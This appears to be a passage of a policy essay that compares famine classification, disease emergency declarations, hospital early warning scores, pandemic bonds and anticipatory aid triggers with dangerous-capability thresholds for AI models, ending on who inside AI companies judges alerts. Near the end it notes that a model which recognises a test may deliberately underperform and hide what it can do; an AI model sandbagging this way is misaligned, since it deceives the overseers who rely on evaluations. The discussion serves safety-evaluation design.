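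Where nobody can weigh and measure children, analysts can use upper-arm circumference. The threshold is then 15 percent of children instead of 30, because the two methods identify different children as malnourished. According to the manual, the methods usually agree only 40 to 50 percent of the time, so analysts also have to consider how the measures relate locally. If the data don't meet these requirements either, the working group and the IPC's Famine Review Committee can still classify a likely famine from all the evidence and expert judgement. Otherwise the map shows the area in grey, for inadequate evidence.

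The Famine Review Committee consists of four to six independent experts and has to examine every finding of famine before publication. It also meets if the working group can't agree, if the IPC's central staff are worried, or if a partner organisation asks for a review. The process usually takes two to three weeks, according to FEWS NET (2024). The committee can make a finding more severe. In November 2020, it concluded that famine was likely in four parts of Pibor county in South Sudan, which the working group had put in Phase 4 (IPC Famine Review Committee, 2020). Governments and international agencies, rather than the IPC, formally declare famines.

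### Conditions now and conditions to come

A current classification describes conditions at the time of the analysis. A projection describes the most likely conditions over a stated future period, allowing for aid that is planned and will probably be delivered. Analysts can project a famine for an area that is still below the thresholds. They can also report a "risk of famine", which means that famine is not the most likely outcome but is a realistic possibility if conditions turn out worse than expected. The IPC does not treat this as a classification and gives no population estimate for it.

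In AI evaluation terms, a finding of current famine means the danger has arrived. Projections and risk statements serve as the early warning.

Much of that warning comes from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds. FEWS NET is an IPC partner and uses the IPC scale, but it can reach conclusions without a national working group's agreement. Its *What is the IPC?* explains that the network publishes a map of current conditions and two projection maps that together cover eight months. It needs the Famine Review Committee's agreement before it publishes a finding of famine.

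The accuracy of the projections is hard to judge. The IPC projected famine in Yemen in 2018, Somalia in 2022 and Gaza in 2024, and confirmed none of them in those years. These may have been three false alarms, or the warnings may have brought enough aid to keep conditions below the thresholds. AI developers face the same difficulty when they add safeguards after an alert and no attack follows. If they count every such alert as false, they will raise their thresholds in response to alerts that may have prevented attacks.

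### Somalia in 2011

FEWS NET and the UN's food security unit for Somalia had been warning of a deepening crisis since the second half of 2010. In July 2011 they classified famine in parts of southern Somalia, where about 490,000 people were living in famine conditions. In *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?*, an article for the development news site Devex, Edwards (2023) cites studies that put the death toll at about 260,000 and found that half of the victims died before the declaration.

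Part of this delay is built into the criteria, because the death rate rises only after people have gone hungry for some time, and analysts usually measure it over about the previous 90 days. In a hypothetical camp of 500,000 people, the death rate climbs steadily over 90 days from 0.5 to 3.5 deaths per 10,000 people per day. A survey covering those 90 days gives an average of 2, the famine threshold, but the daily rate passed 2 about 45 days before the survey. By the time of the survey, 9,000 people have died, about 6,750 more than if the rate had stayed at 0.5. Analysing the survey and reviewing the finding then take several more weeks.

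The IPC warns in its fact sheet that action taken after a famine declaration will be late "because many people will have died" by then. A criterion based on deaths can confirm a famine and help settle disputes about whether one is occurring, but it is met too late for anyone to prevent the famine.

Evaluators can run capability tests before anyone has used a model to cause harm. This is an advantage over the death rate used in famine classification, which, like a count of confirmed attacks, measures harm that has already happened. But slow tests can also lag, as the laboratory trial with novices did.

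### Sudan in 2023 and 2024

War broke out between Sudan's army and a paramilitary force, the RSF, in April 2023. *A Fatal Delay*, a December 2024 Reuters investigation, reconstructs what followed in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near the city of al-Fashir.

In August 2023 the IPC put al-Fashir and its surroundings, including the camp, in Phase 4. It projected an improvement to Phase 3 because it expected the harvest and the reopening of roads and markets to ease the shortage. Instead, the fighting destroyed markets and supply routes, and the harvest was below average. Daniel Maxwell, a member of the Famine Review Committee, told Reuters that the IPC had focused its methods on weather and economics and given too little weight to conflict, which had been the leading driver of famine for more than two decades. An AI evaluation has the same weakness if its threat model leaves out the route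 attackers are most likely to take.

In January 2024, doctors from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) screened children in Zamzam and found nearly 25 percent acutely malnourished, well above the 15 percent threshold. This was soon after the harvest, when food is normally most plentiful. The Sudanese government, which led the IPC working group, refused to accept the survey. Diplomats said it was resisting a famine finding that would bring pressure to let aid into areas held by the RSF. A regional health official told Reuters that MSF had exaggerated its numbers, which MSF denied.

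In March the IPC announced that it lacked the data to update its classifications and issued a shorter alert that recommended an urgent response. The working group then missed its own deadline in May. In June it placed Zamzam in Phase 4, with an estimated 10 percent of people in Phase 5, and listed it among 14 areas at risk of famine. The report did not mention the MSF survey. A risk statement doesn't trigger a formal review, so the working group could acknowledge the danger without starting one.

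FEWS NET had concluded that Zamzam and two other camps were already in famine, and requested a review on the day the June report came out. On 1 August, nearly seven months after the screening, the Famine Review Committee confirmed the famine in Zamzam. It found the MSF data statistically valid and relied on Reuters' satellite images, which showed burial grounds expanding quickly.

Most of that time passed before anyone requested a review. An automatic review of the January survey could have saved months, while a faster committee could have saved a few weeks. Reuters counted an average of 1.5 new graves a day at the camp in December 2023 and four a day after the August finding.

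This case shows how people can read missing data as safety. The March alert described worsening conditions but did not assign a new phase, so the last full classification stayed in place while the camp deteriorated. Zamzam was already in Phase 4, thousands of people were arriving, and the one recent survey showed malnutrition above the threshold. When data are missing and the other signs are this bad, the sensible default is to presume the worse phase until someone shows otherwise. Anthropic's old policy placed the burden of proof the same way. Presuming famine wherever data are missing would be impractical, because far too many places would qualify.

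The IPC has since changed its procedure. If evidence points to famine and there are exceptional circumstances, such as government interference or delay, its technical experts must take over the analysis within two weeks. But a government can still refuse to take part. In December 2024 Sudan withdrew from the IPC, just before the publication of a report expected to show famine in five areas.

### Gaza in 2024 and 2025

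Also in December 2024, FEWS NET published a report warning of famine in northern Gaza and withdrew it within days, after the US ambassador to Israel publicly criticised it for using outdated population figures.

The size of the population matters because the mortality threshold is a rate. If eight people a day were dying of hunger among 70,000, the rate would be about 1.1 per 10,000, below the famine threshold. Among 15,000, it would be about 5.3, far above the threshold. Fewer people would be in danger in the smaller population, but a larger share of them would be dying. The dispute over the figures was therefore a good reason to recalculate, but not evidence that people in northern Gaza had enough to eat. Outsiders also struggle to tell a correction from political pressure when the government that pays for an analysis objects to it.

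In August 2025 the IPC confirmed famine with reasonable evidence in the Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. Israel's government rejected the finding and accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 percent. The IPC manual had included the 15 percent threshold for arm measurements since at least 2021, so the IPC did not invent a lower threshold for Gaza, though this doesn't prove that the measurements were good. Google could not defend its CBRN threshold in the same way, because it redefined the threshold after a model had triggered the alert.

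Ferris notes in *Gaza and Sudan show why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI* that 2025 was the first year since the IPC began in which two famines were on record at once.

Political pressure on famine analysis is common. Masri, Nelson and colleagues (2024) report in *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It’s failing* that governments and rebels obstruct the IPC to avoid famine declarations. According to Devex, Mark Lowcock, the UN's former humanitarian chief, claimed that the Ethiopian authorities slowed a famine review for Tigray, though others dispute his account. Governments can also exaggerate hunger to attract money. A six-country study published on ReliefWeb concluded that removing political interference altogether is "simply not a realistic goal" and looked for ways to manage it.

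### Too many areas just below 20 percent

Pressure can also affect thousands of ordinary assessments without anyone blocking a report. Lentz, Baylis, Michelson and Kim looked for signs of this at the boundary between Phases 2 and 3, where an area begins to qualify for urgent help.

If working groups estimated hunger without regard to the 20 percent threshold, the number of areas should change smoothly across it. Lentz and colleagues grouped 9,394 assessments by the share of people in Phase 3 or worse, in steps of five percentage points, and fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many assessments each group would contain if the threshold had no effect. The group just below the threshold, at 15 percent, contained 46 percent more assessments than expected. The groups at 25 and 30 percent contained 15 and 19 percent fewer. The group at 20 percent contained only 3 percent fewer, which could be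 due to chance. The surplus below the threshold roughly equalled the shortage above it, so working groups had probably placed some areas below the threshold that belonged above it. By a rough calculation, this left out 16.3 million people who should have counted as in crisis.

The researchers also examined 1,849 assessments for which they had the working groups' survey data. The working groups had put 226.9 million people in Phase 3 or worse. A plain average of the hunger indicators gave 293.1 million, or 66.2 million more. On this measure, the IPC missed more than one in five people in crisis. Using the most alarming indicator in each area instead of the average raised the total to 488.2 million.

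In this smaller sample, clustering near the threshold would account for only about 6.5 percent of the undercount. Removing the 20 percent line would therefore correct little of it, because working groups were also cautious about areas whose figures were far from that line.

However, a working group may have good reason to depart from the average of the indicators. It may know that one indicator is unreliable locally, or it may lower its estimate because aid is on the way. Lentz and colleagues tested the first possibility by leaving out each indicator in turn, and the undercount remained. They could test the effect of aid only in Afghanistan, where they found weak evidence that it explained some of the difference. They found no undercount for Phase 4 and above.

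The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more. Working groups apparently resolved uncertainty by choosing lower numbers, perhaps because they feared raising a false alarm. More than 20 decision-makers and analysts told the researchers that people commonly worried IPC figures were inflated. Donors' suspicion of exaggeration may itself make the figures less accurate, if analysts lower their estimates in anticipation of it.

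*Inside the black box* found that the vast majority of assessments complied with the IPC's guidance, but that the guidance allows a wide range of conclusions from the same data.

AI developers have at least as much room for judgement, and a stronger reason to end up below the threshold, since they assess their own products. Nobody can yet check whether they favour ratings below it, because finding a surplus of 46 percent took thousands of assessments on one scale. Developers have published perhaps a few dozen, on different tests and often without saying where the threshold lies. A simpler safeguard would be to have experts rate a model's test records before they learn which rating would trigger an alert.

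### Do strict criteria cost lives?

Arif Husain, chief economist of the UN's World Food Programme, told Edwards that the process for identifying a famine has become too cumbersome. The IPC designed it when most famines came from slow emergencies such as drought, which leave time for large surveys. In a war, aid workers may have access to a place for only a few hours. Husain wants a method that takes "hours and not weeks".

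IPC officials defend the slower process. A classification can involve up to 100 analysts and many rounds of debate. Jose Lopez, who manages the programme, said this is meant to keep politics out. Luca Russo, who chaired its steering committee, thought the worst mistake would be to declare a famine where there is none, "as people will not listen next time". Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET added that the word "famine" draws resources to one area and away from others. A false declaration could therefore lead to deaths elsewhere and damage the IPC's reputation.

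Husain's proposal would help where analysts lack data, but it would not have helped much in Zamzam, where MSF had collected usable data by January and the government rejected them. Accepting weaker evidence would make famine harder for governments to conceal but also easier to exaggerate.

Both camps may be arguing about the wrong threshold. Emily Farr of Oxfam told Edwards that donors need to act earlier, and that the classification itself doesn't come too late. Roy made much the same point and complained that countries remain in Phases 3 and 4 for months or years without enough help. According to *The integrated food security phase classification system* (2026), most IPC analyses concern places that are not in famine and are meant to get help there before famine develops. By the end of 2023, aid groups had about half the $2.6 billion they needed for Sudan, although the area around Zamzam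 had been in Phase 4 since August.

If donors wait for Phase 5, people's survival depends on the distinction that analysts find hardest to make. *Inside the black box* cites research by Maxwell and others, who visited households and found it extremely difficult to tell those in Phase 4 from those in Phase 5. Strict criteria for famine would do much less harm if donors released more of the money at Phase 3 or 4, as they do under some agreements that set the trigger in advance.

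Donors may also wait if the label sounds uncertain. The IPC used to call a famine with incomplete evidence "famine likely". Under its manual, such cases required the same immediate large-scale action as a confirmed famine. Russo told Edwards that the label still caused confusion, and that donors had been slow to respond when the IPC used it in South Sudan. He preferred to call it a famine and add that some data were missing. Google's statement that it "could not rule out" that a model was "approaching" a threshold may also sound too tentative to act on.

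AI developers can also leave too much until the highest level, as OpenAI did with its safeguards for Critical cyber capabilities.

### Changing the mortality criterion

Some researchers want to revise the criteria. L.H. Lumey, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, argues that the IPC's mortality thresholds suit the rural African settings it developed them for, but not middle-income cities. His main example, according to Columbia University, is the Dutch famine of 1944 and 1945. In March 1945, mortality in the major Dutch cities was four times its prewar level among infants and seven times its prewar level among children aged one to four. These rates would still not have met the current famine threshold for children under five.

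This happens because the threshold is an absolute number. Where few children normally die, the death rate can rise many times over without reaching it. The IPC already allows for this in Phase 4, where an area can meet the mortality criterion if its death rate is more than double the usual one, but not in Phase 5.

Lumey and his co-authors also propose using earlier signs. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul amid delayed responses* mentions falling birth weights and jumps in mortality within particular age groups. In the Netherlands, birth weights and the number of births fell before child deaths rose steeply.

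A relative measure seems worth adding, because a sevenfold rise in child deaths is a disaster whatever the starting point. Replacing the death rate with birth weights is a harder choice. Birth weights would give earlier warning, but someone has to weigh the babies and keep records, and war can stop that as easily as it stops mortality surveys. Birth weights can also fall for reasons other than hunger. They seem better suited to triggering a review or an early release of aid than to confirming a famine.

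### Monitoring in 2026

Version 3.1 of the manual still appears to be in force. The IPC has added an annex, *Protocolos para la clasificación de crisis alimentarias y nutricionales prolongadas*, whose newer rules for long-lasting crises replace the old scale for chronic hunger. FEWS NET, which went offline in early 2025 when the US government cut foreign aid, is back and uses the same version.

Usable data on acute hunger is becoming scarcer. The *Global Report on Food Crises*, an annual survey by a group of agencies, selected 65 countries and territories for its 2026 edition. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that 18 of them had no data or none that met the survey's technical standards, and that this was the lowest coverage in a decade. The *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026) could compare 2024 with 2025 in only 31 countries and territories.

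Aid cuts have led some people to suggest that AI could make up for lost hunger monitoring. FEWS NET's experts told Ferris that AI models should not replace existing monitoring. According to UC Santa Barbara, Lentz and her co-authors similarly think machine learning could improve data collection and modelling but should not take over the IPC's process. A model that predicts hunger needs recent surveys to check its predictions against, and those surveys are disappearing.

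PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) counts 266 million people facing acute hunger in 2025, compared with 282 million in 2023. Many countries are missing from the count, so the lower figure isn't good evidence that hunger has fallen. Funding for food crises fell.

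## What do disease, hospital and disaster alerts add?

At Zamzam camp, months passed between a survey that found famine-level malnutrition and the review that confirmed a famine, because no rule required anyone to start the review. The treaty on disease outbreaks has such a rule. Hospital scores have rules for one extreme reading among normal ones, pandemic insurance has rules for several conditions that must all hold at once, and drought aid has rules for a danger that is still only a forecast.

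### Reporting an outbreak and declaring an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, separate the duty to report an outbreak from the decision to declare an emergency. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report of a health event. It uses four questions, set out in the WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* (the WHO is the World Health Organization):

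- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is it likely enough to spread to other countries that the risk is significant?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If any two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, including SARS and polio caused by wild poliovirus, a single case is enough. With fewer than two yes answers, the government need not report yet, but should reassess the event when it learns more.

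This threshold is low, since 11 of the 16 possible combinations of answers lead to notification. The government only has to show that the event might be an emergency.

The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, normally after consulting a committee of experts. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan) cites an analysis that found these committees had applied the criteria inconsistently.

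In 2014 the delay came at this second stage. Ebola broke out in Guinea in December 2013, and the WHO declared an emergency on 8 August 2014. By then there had been about 1,700 reported cases and 930 deaths, according to EBSCO's *WHO Categorizes West African Ebola Outbreak as International Concern*. Cheng and Satter (2015) reported in the Associated Press article *Emails* that WHO staff had raised the possibility of a declaration two months earlier. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel could not establish why warnings from May to July had failed to produce an adequate response (Medical Xpress, 2015). Its full report called the delays in declaring the emergency "significant and unjustifiable" (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015).

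By May 2015 the epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people, so over 90% of the deaths came after the declaration. An earlier declaration might have prevented many of them, but nobody can say how many, because a declaration does not itself supply doctors or beds.

A declaration can also harm the countries it is meant to help. The panel found that travel restrictions had harmed the countries with Ebola, and Madhav and colleagues note that South Africa suffered for being the first to report the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Governments that expect such treatment have a reason to report late. The panel therefore suggested an intermediate alert to raise the alarm before a full emergency is declared, and WHO officials agreed to put the idea before member states.

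Amendments that took effect in September 2025 instead added a level at the top, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency, caused by a communicable disease, that has spread widely to and within several countries, exceeds what their health systems can handle, causes substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid, equitable international action by whole governments and societies. A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions.

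The new level had its first test in May 2026, when a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced an international emergency on 17 May, but not a pandemic emergency. Congo had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Uganda had two confirmed cases with no apparent link to each other. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee. The committee met two days later and agreed.

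The WHO Director-General treated missing information as a reason for concern. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed count. The announcement initially also listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital. When a second test came back negative, the WHO corrected the text the same day but left the emergency in place because the other evidence was sufficient.

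The declaration was fast, but it couldn't make up for slow detection. The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone identified it, and by 20 May there were almost 600 suspected cases.

The highest alert can also become the only one that brings help. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an independent panel's report on mpox, a disease that had circulated in Central and West Africa for over 50 years. The WHO declared emergencies in 2022 and August 2024. Between the two declarations, cases rose in Congo and a new variant began to spread through sexual contact. "A lot of alarm bells were ringing, but nobody was really listening," said Els Torreele, who wrote the report. Even a formal emergency did not guarantee a response where the danger was greatest. After the 2022 declaration, vaccines went to wealthy countries but not to Congo.

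### One extreme reading in a hospital

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, to find patients who are getting worse. Nurses measure six vital signs and give each one zero to three points according to how far it is from normal. They add two points if the patient is receiving oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017) gives the ranges. For instance, a pulse of 51 to 90 beats a minute scores zero, 91 to 110 scores one, 111 to 130 scores two, and 131 or more scores three.

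The table pairs each threshold in the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 2* (2017) with the response that the College's *Chart 4* (2017) requires.

| Score | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1 to 4 in total | Every 4 to 6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more |
| 3 for any one sign | Every hour | A nurse informs the medical team, which decides whether to escalate |
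| 5 or 6 in total | Every hour | Urgent assessment by clinicians skilled in acute illness |
| 7 or more in total | Chart 2 calls for an urgent or emergency response | The team must include staff with critical care skills |

A patient who breathes 22 times a minute scores two points, and a pulse of 95, a temperature of 38.5°C and a systolic blood pressure of 105 add one point each. None of these readings is alarming alone, but the total of five requires an urgent assessment. Another patient has a pulse of 135 and otherwise normal readings, for a total of three. A nurse would ordinarily decide how to respond to that total, but the medical team must be involved because one reading is extreme.

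After a single extreme reading, the rule requires a doctor's review and hourly checks rather than the full emergency response, because a sensor may have slipped or the patient may just have climbed the stairs. If the patient is deteriorating, other signs will soon raise the total.

The score separates patients reasonably well, but less well than hospital staff would like. When researchers compare a reading from a patient who later deteriorated with one from a patient who did not, the first is higher about 78 to 85 percent of the time, depending on which readings they include. Among patients whom staff would try to resuscitate, serious deterioration is rare, yet alerts are frequent and still miss many patients who need help. Answering every alert at the current thresholds would take clinicians away from patients they had identified in other ways.

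In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, ten will deteriorate in the next day. The score flags six of them, along with 15 percent of the other 990, or about 149 patients, so only 4 percent of the 155 alerts are correct. The flagged patients need hourly checks, or 3,720 sets of measurements a day. The other 845 need 3,380 if nurses check them every six hours. More than half of the measurements therefore go to less than a sixth of the patients.

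Staff who answer this many false alarms may start to respond slowly or not at all, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue, and this can cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive threshold. If the invented hospital lowered its threshold, the score might flag eight of the ten deteriorating patients and 35 percent of the rest, or about 355 alerts in all. If staff then answered only half of the alerts in time, four deteriorating patients would get help. At the higher threshold, six would get help if staff answered every alert. A threshold's real detection rate is the share of dangers it flags multiplied by the share of those alerts that people act on.

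### Pandemic bonds and the cross-border condition

After the slow response to Ebola in 2014, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which arranged up to $425 million of insurance for the world's poorest countries. Donors paid the premiums. Part of the insurance took the form of bonds, and investors in them lost money if an outbreak met the conditions for a payout. In return, they received high interest, which was 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark rate on the riskier bonds, according to GlobalCapital.

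The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus. All of them had to hold:

- There were at least 250 cases, counted over a rolling period.
- At least 250 people had died in the countries that borrow from the World Bank.
- Twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 percent of the cases.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
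- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially, as calculated by an independent firm.

The bonds had separate conditions for Ebola, and an outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018 showed what those conditions could exclude. The riskier bonds required 250 deaths. Artemis, an insurance trade publication, reported 481 confirmed deaths by 23 February 2019. But the outbreak had stayed inside Congo, and Michael Bennett of the World Bank told Strohecker that a payout required a set number of confirmed cases or deaths in more than one country. The outbreak later reached 3,243 cases and 2,169 deaths, and GlobalCapital reported that the bonds still had not paid, apparently because too few people had died in any other country.

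Madhav and colleagues argue that the trigger worked as written, because the World Bank had designed the insurance for epidemics in several countries, and that critics should instead have debated whether this was the right event to insure. They are right that the trigger matched the design, but requiring spread to several countries conflicts with the aim of containing an outbreak. Health workers who keep Ebola from crossing a border also prevent the payout that could help them contain it.

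Congo did get money from the same facility, through a separate "cash window" that let the World Bank and its donors fund responses to outbreaks that did not meet the insurance conditions. The window paid $50 million for this outbreak in 2019. Donors could therefore use their discretion to add a payment when the formula did not trigger one. Madhav and colleagues found no comparable scheme that could correct the opposite error, a payout that the event did not warrant.

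COVID-19 did meet the insurance conditions, but slowly. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. The growth condition first held for the week beginning 31 March. The independent firm needed the following week's data to confirm this, and dated its report 16 April. The facility announced the trigger the next day, 11 weeks after the WHO's declaration. Its steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries on 27 April, but the last of the money did not reach them until 30 September, five and a half months after the trigger.

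An alert that requires several conditions triggers only when the last one is met, so adding a condition can delay it even if that condition is certain to be met eventually. The 12-week wait alone prevented any payout in the weeks when containment was most likely to work. After the WHO's declaration, however, the payment process caused twice as much delay as the trigger did, so a simpler rule would have solved only part of the problem.

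The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had just 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the insurance triggered, which suggests that the money came early in their own epidemics. But the figure is hard to interpret because countries with few laboratories report few cases. The trigger had the same weakness. As Madhav and colleagues observe, laboratory confirmation can be scarcest in the countries that most need the money, so a rule that requires it may exclude countries that have the disease but lack the tests to confirm it.

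Critics especially criticized the growth condition because outsiders could not easily repeat the calculation. Madhav and colleagues think it came from a compromise between countries at risk, which wanted money quickly and with few conditions, and investors, who wanted indisputable evidence that an outbreak was still getting worse. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

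Madhav and colleagues recommend that designers test a draft trigger on past epidemics, including some that should not set it off, and revise it until the results are sensible. For rare events, they add simulated epidemics. They warn against designing a trigger around the last disaster. They also show how literally a rule can apply, using an invented insurance policy that pays out after 20 deaths from the Nipah virus. In an outbreak of 40 cases, 19 people die in the first three weeks. The 20th death comes a week later, so the policy pays only as the outbreak ends.

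### Paying out on a forecast in Somalia

Anticipatory action schemes use forecasts to release aid money before a disaster peaks. Many have two triggers. A readiness trigger uses an early, uncertain forecast to get staff and supplies into position, and an action trigger uses a later, more certain one to release the main funds. If the later forecast is less severe and doesn't meet the action trigger, the agencies have spent money only on preparing.

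The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, ran its first such pilot in Somalia, with a single trigger based on the IPC phases used to classify hunger. According to the Anticipation Hub (2021), for the trigger to be met, forecasters had to expect more than 20 percent of the population to be in Phase 3 or above. They also had to expect either a further 5 percent increase in that group or more than 2.5 percent of the population in Phase 4 or above.

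The wording is ambiguous. If 22 percent of people are in Phase 3 or above, an increase of 5 percent could mean a rise to about 23 percent or, if it means percentage points, to 27 percent. Lentz and colleagues found signs that analysts place some areas just below the 20 percent line, and any such bias would also affect a trigger that relies on the analysts' figures. Tying money to the line could instead bias the figures upward.

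The plan nearly triggered in 2019. In June 2020, forecasters expected 22 percent of Somalis to be in Phase 3 or above from July to September, and the UN's emergency fund, CERF, released $15 million. OCHA had written the plan for drought, but the hunger came from locusts, floods and COVID-19. OCHA acted anyway, partly because a trigger is meant to remove doubt about when to act.

Gettliffe (2021) reviewed the process for the Centre for Disaster Protection in *Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia*, using 24 interviews, documents and observation of meetings. After submitting proposals, agencies received CERF money much faster than they had before. But they had to rework activities planned for drought, decide again which areas to help, and fit the work to three crises that would peak at different times. Their main constraint appeared to be their capacity to carry out the work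 rather than money. Work continued until December, although the forecast covered only July to September. Gettliffe found it unclear how far the activities had reduced harm in advance rather than relieving it afterwards.

The UN's coordinator in Somalia was more positive, reporting to CERF that the money had helped to protect 638,718 people and to raise another $181 million. These are the programme's own claims, and the number of people reached does not show how much worse off they would have been without early aid. Gettliffe's interviews don't show this either, because they were about how the plan worked for the agencies.

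The forecast met the trigger again in 2021, this time with drought approaching. According to CERF, it put 21.5 percent of the population in Phase 3 or above and 3.2 percent in Phase 4 or above. CERF released $20 million for 661,166 people. The rule identified rising hunger in both years, but the cause matched the plan only in 2021.

Gettliffe concluded that a trigger should be specific to the disaster. GIScience's *QGIS Trigger Workflow for Somalia* describes another Somali scheme that does this by requiring forecasts of both food insecurity and drought, with drought measured by a rainfall index. The drought condition ensures that a drought plan responds to drought, but it would also have excluded the 2020 crisis. A country that uses it therefore needs other plans, or a reserve like the World Bank's cash window, for hunger with other causes.

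### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and find that no other sector shares all its key features. They note that several industries adopted safety thresholds only after a disaster. The United States passed its first dam safety law of this kind in 1978, after a series of dam failures. AI developers are trying to set thresholds before they have a similar record of failures, which limits what they can borrow from other industries.

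Hospitals can check an early warning score against thousands of patients, and they usually find out within days who deteriorated. AI evaluators have very few confirmed cases. One is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which concerned a single kind of danger. If a hospital score flags all of 300 patients who deteriorated, we can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 1 percent of such patients. If an AI evaluation flags three out of three models known to be dangerous, its miss rate could be up to 63 percent by the same calculation.

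International health emergencies are rare, and the pandemic bonds covered events so unusual that the bonds' designers had to rely partly on simulation. In this respect, both systems are closer to AI evaluation than hospital scores are, and both have had trouble with their thresholds.

Medical tests also stay informative for longer than AI tests. A pulse of 135 is as worrying now as it was in 2017, but AI tests can become too easy within months, as Google's hard cyber challenges did between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Viruses change too, and the new mpox variant spread differently from earlier ones. But laboratories can usually update a virus test faster than evaluators can build a realistic cyberattack or run a trial with novices.

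A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. Hospital alerts do not have to allow for this, because a patient's pulse does not slow down to avoid triggering one. The nearest parallel is in how people report disease and hunger. Sudanese officials, for example, rejected the malnutrition survey at Zamzam, but reviewers could turn to satellite images of graves, which the government did not control. Evaluators can look for similar evidence in a model's internal activity or its behaviour in ordinary use, but a capability that the model has never used leaves no comparable evidence.

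Because of these differences, AI developers cannot copy the thresholds. There is no reason to think that two yes answers out of four, a total of five points or 20 percent of a population would be the right threshold for an AI model. Developers also can't assume that a combination of indicators will have the same error rates as in medicine.

The health regulations' separation of reporting from judgement transfers well to capability evaluations, because it does not depend on known error rates. A developer could require evaluators to report any result that meets a few broad conditions, even if they doubt that it is serious. This takes little effort, and a later reviewer can correct a false alarm. Reporting was not enough by itself in 2014, so the review needs a deadline. The experience of 2026 supports treating gaps in the evidence as a reason to act, which matters even more when a model may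 be hiding what it can do.

Developers can also adopt hospitals' graded response to an extreme reading. One extreme result should bring in a specialist at once, but it need not stop a release. Alarm fatigue is a smaller problem for capability evaluations, since a developer may have only a few alerts a year. It is a serious problem for automated monitors like those OpenAI uses to watch its models at work, which can page staff at any hour. Nurses also keep rescoring a patient after an alert, so they can see whether the total is rising, for example from five to nine. Outsiders could not track Google's repeated cyber alert in this way.

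The bonds' cross-border condition is the clearest warning for AI. A rule would repeat that mistake if it required proof of misuse, or of damage outside the laboratory, before a capability result could count towards an alert, because that proof arrives only after safeguards have failed. The cash window suggests a better use of discretion, letting experts raise an alert that the formula missed.

Anticipatory action carries over to AI less fully because it needs a usable forecast, and experts' predictions of when AI would match virologists were off by years. Somalia's experience with a general trigger is still relevant. A company can use a general measure of progress, such as perplexity, to decide when to start more testing, but it should tie each set of safeguards to a test of the specific danger those safeguards address.

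A more accurate threshold would not have brought vaccines to Congo after the 2022 mpox declaration, and it would have done little for famine relief while donors waited for the most severe label. AI developers can avoid similar failures to act on alerts, even without a long record of disasters, by deciding now which safeguards to pay for at the lower alert.

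## Who decides that an alert is serious, and what must follow?

An alert about a dangerous capability usually starts with a few evaluators and passes through several groups of people before anyone acts on it. Each group can confirm it, dismiss it or delay it. Most of these people work for the company that wants to release the model.

### Inside the company

The evaluators know the test best. They can dismiss an alert before anyone else hears of it by attributing the score to a fault in the test, or delay it by running the test again. They may well be right about the fault, but they work for the company and their colleagues are waiting to release the model, which could bias their judgment. An escalation rule can limit this discretion by requiring evaluators to report every score above the threshold, along with any doubts about it.

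The next people to see the alert may have a larger stake in the release. Under Amazon's safety framework, any result above the capability threshold goes to the senior vice president for the team that develops the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The vice president is well placed to arrange a fix, but is also responsible for getting the model finished.

Other high-risk industries try to separate the people who take risks from those who challenge them. SaferAI, a research organisation, looked for this separation when it scored twelve developers on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Seven scored 10 percent or less for having someone whose job is to challenge management's decisions about risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic had a clearly defined executive for these risks, its Responsible Scaling Officer, but SaferAI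 could not tell whether the officer was meant to make the decisions or to challenge them. OpenAI scored 90 percent for having an advisory committee but only 50 percent for its power to challenge, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without the committee.

Senior executives usually make the final decision, and they are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals. Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50 percent on describing how they decide whether a model may go ahead, but many frameworks leave it unclear who could veto the decision. A board can act as a check on executives because its members are less involved in the product, though they too have a duty to the company. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and at the Korean company Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Nine developers scored 10 percent or less on board oversight of risk.

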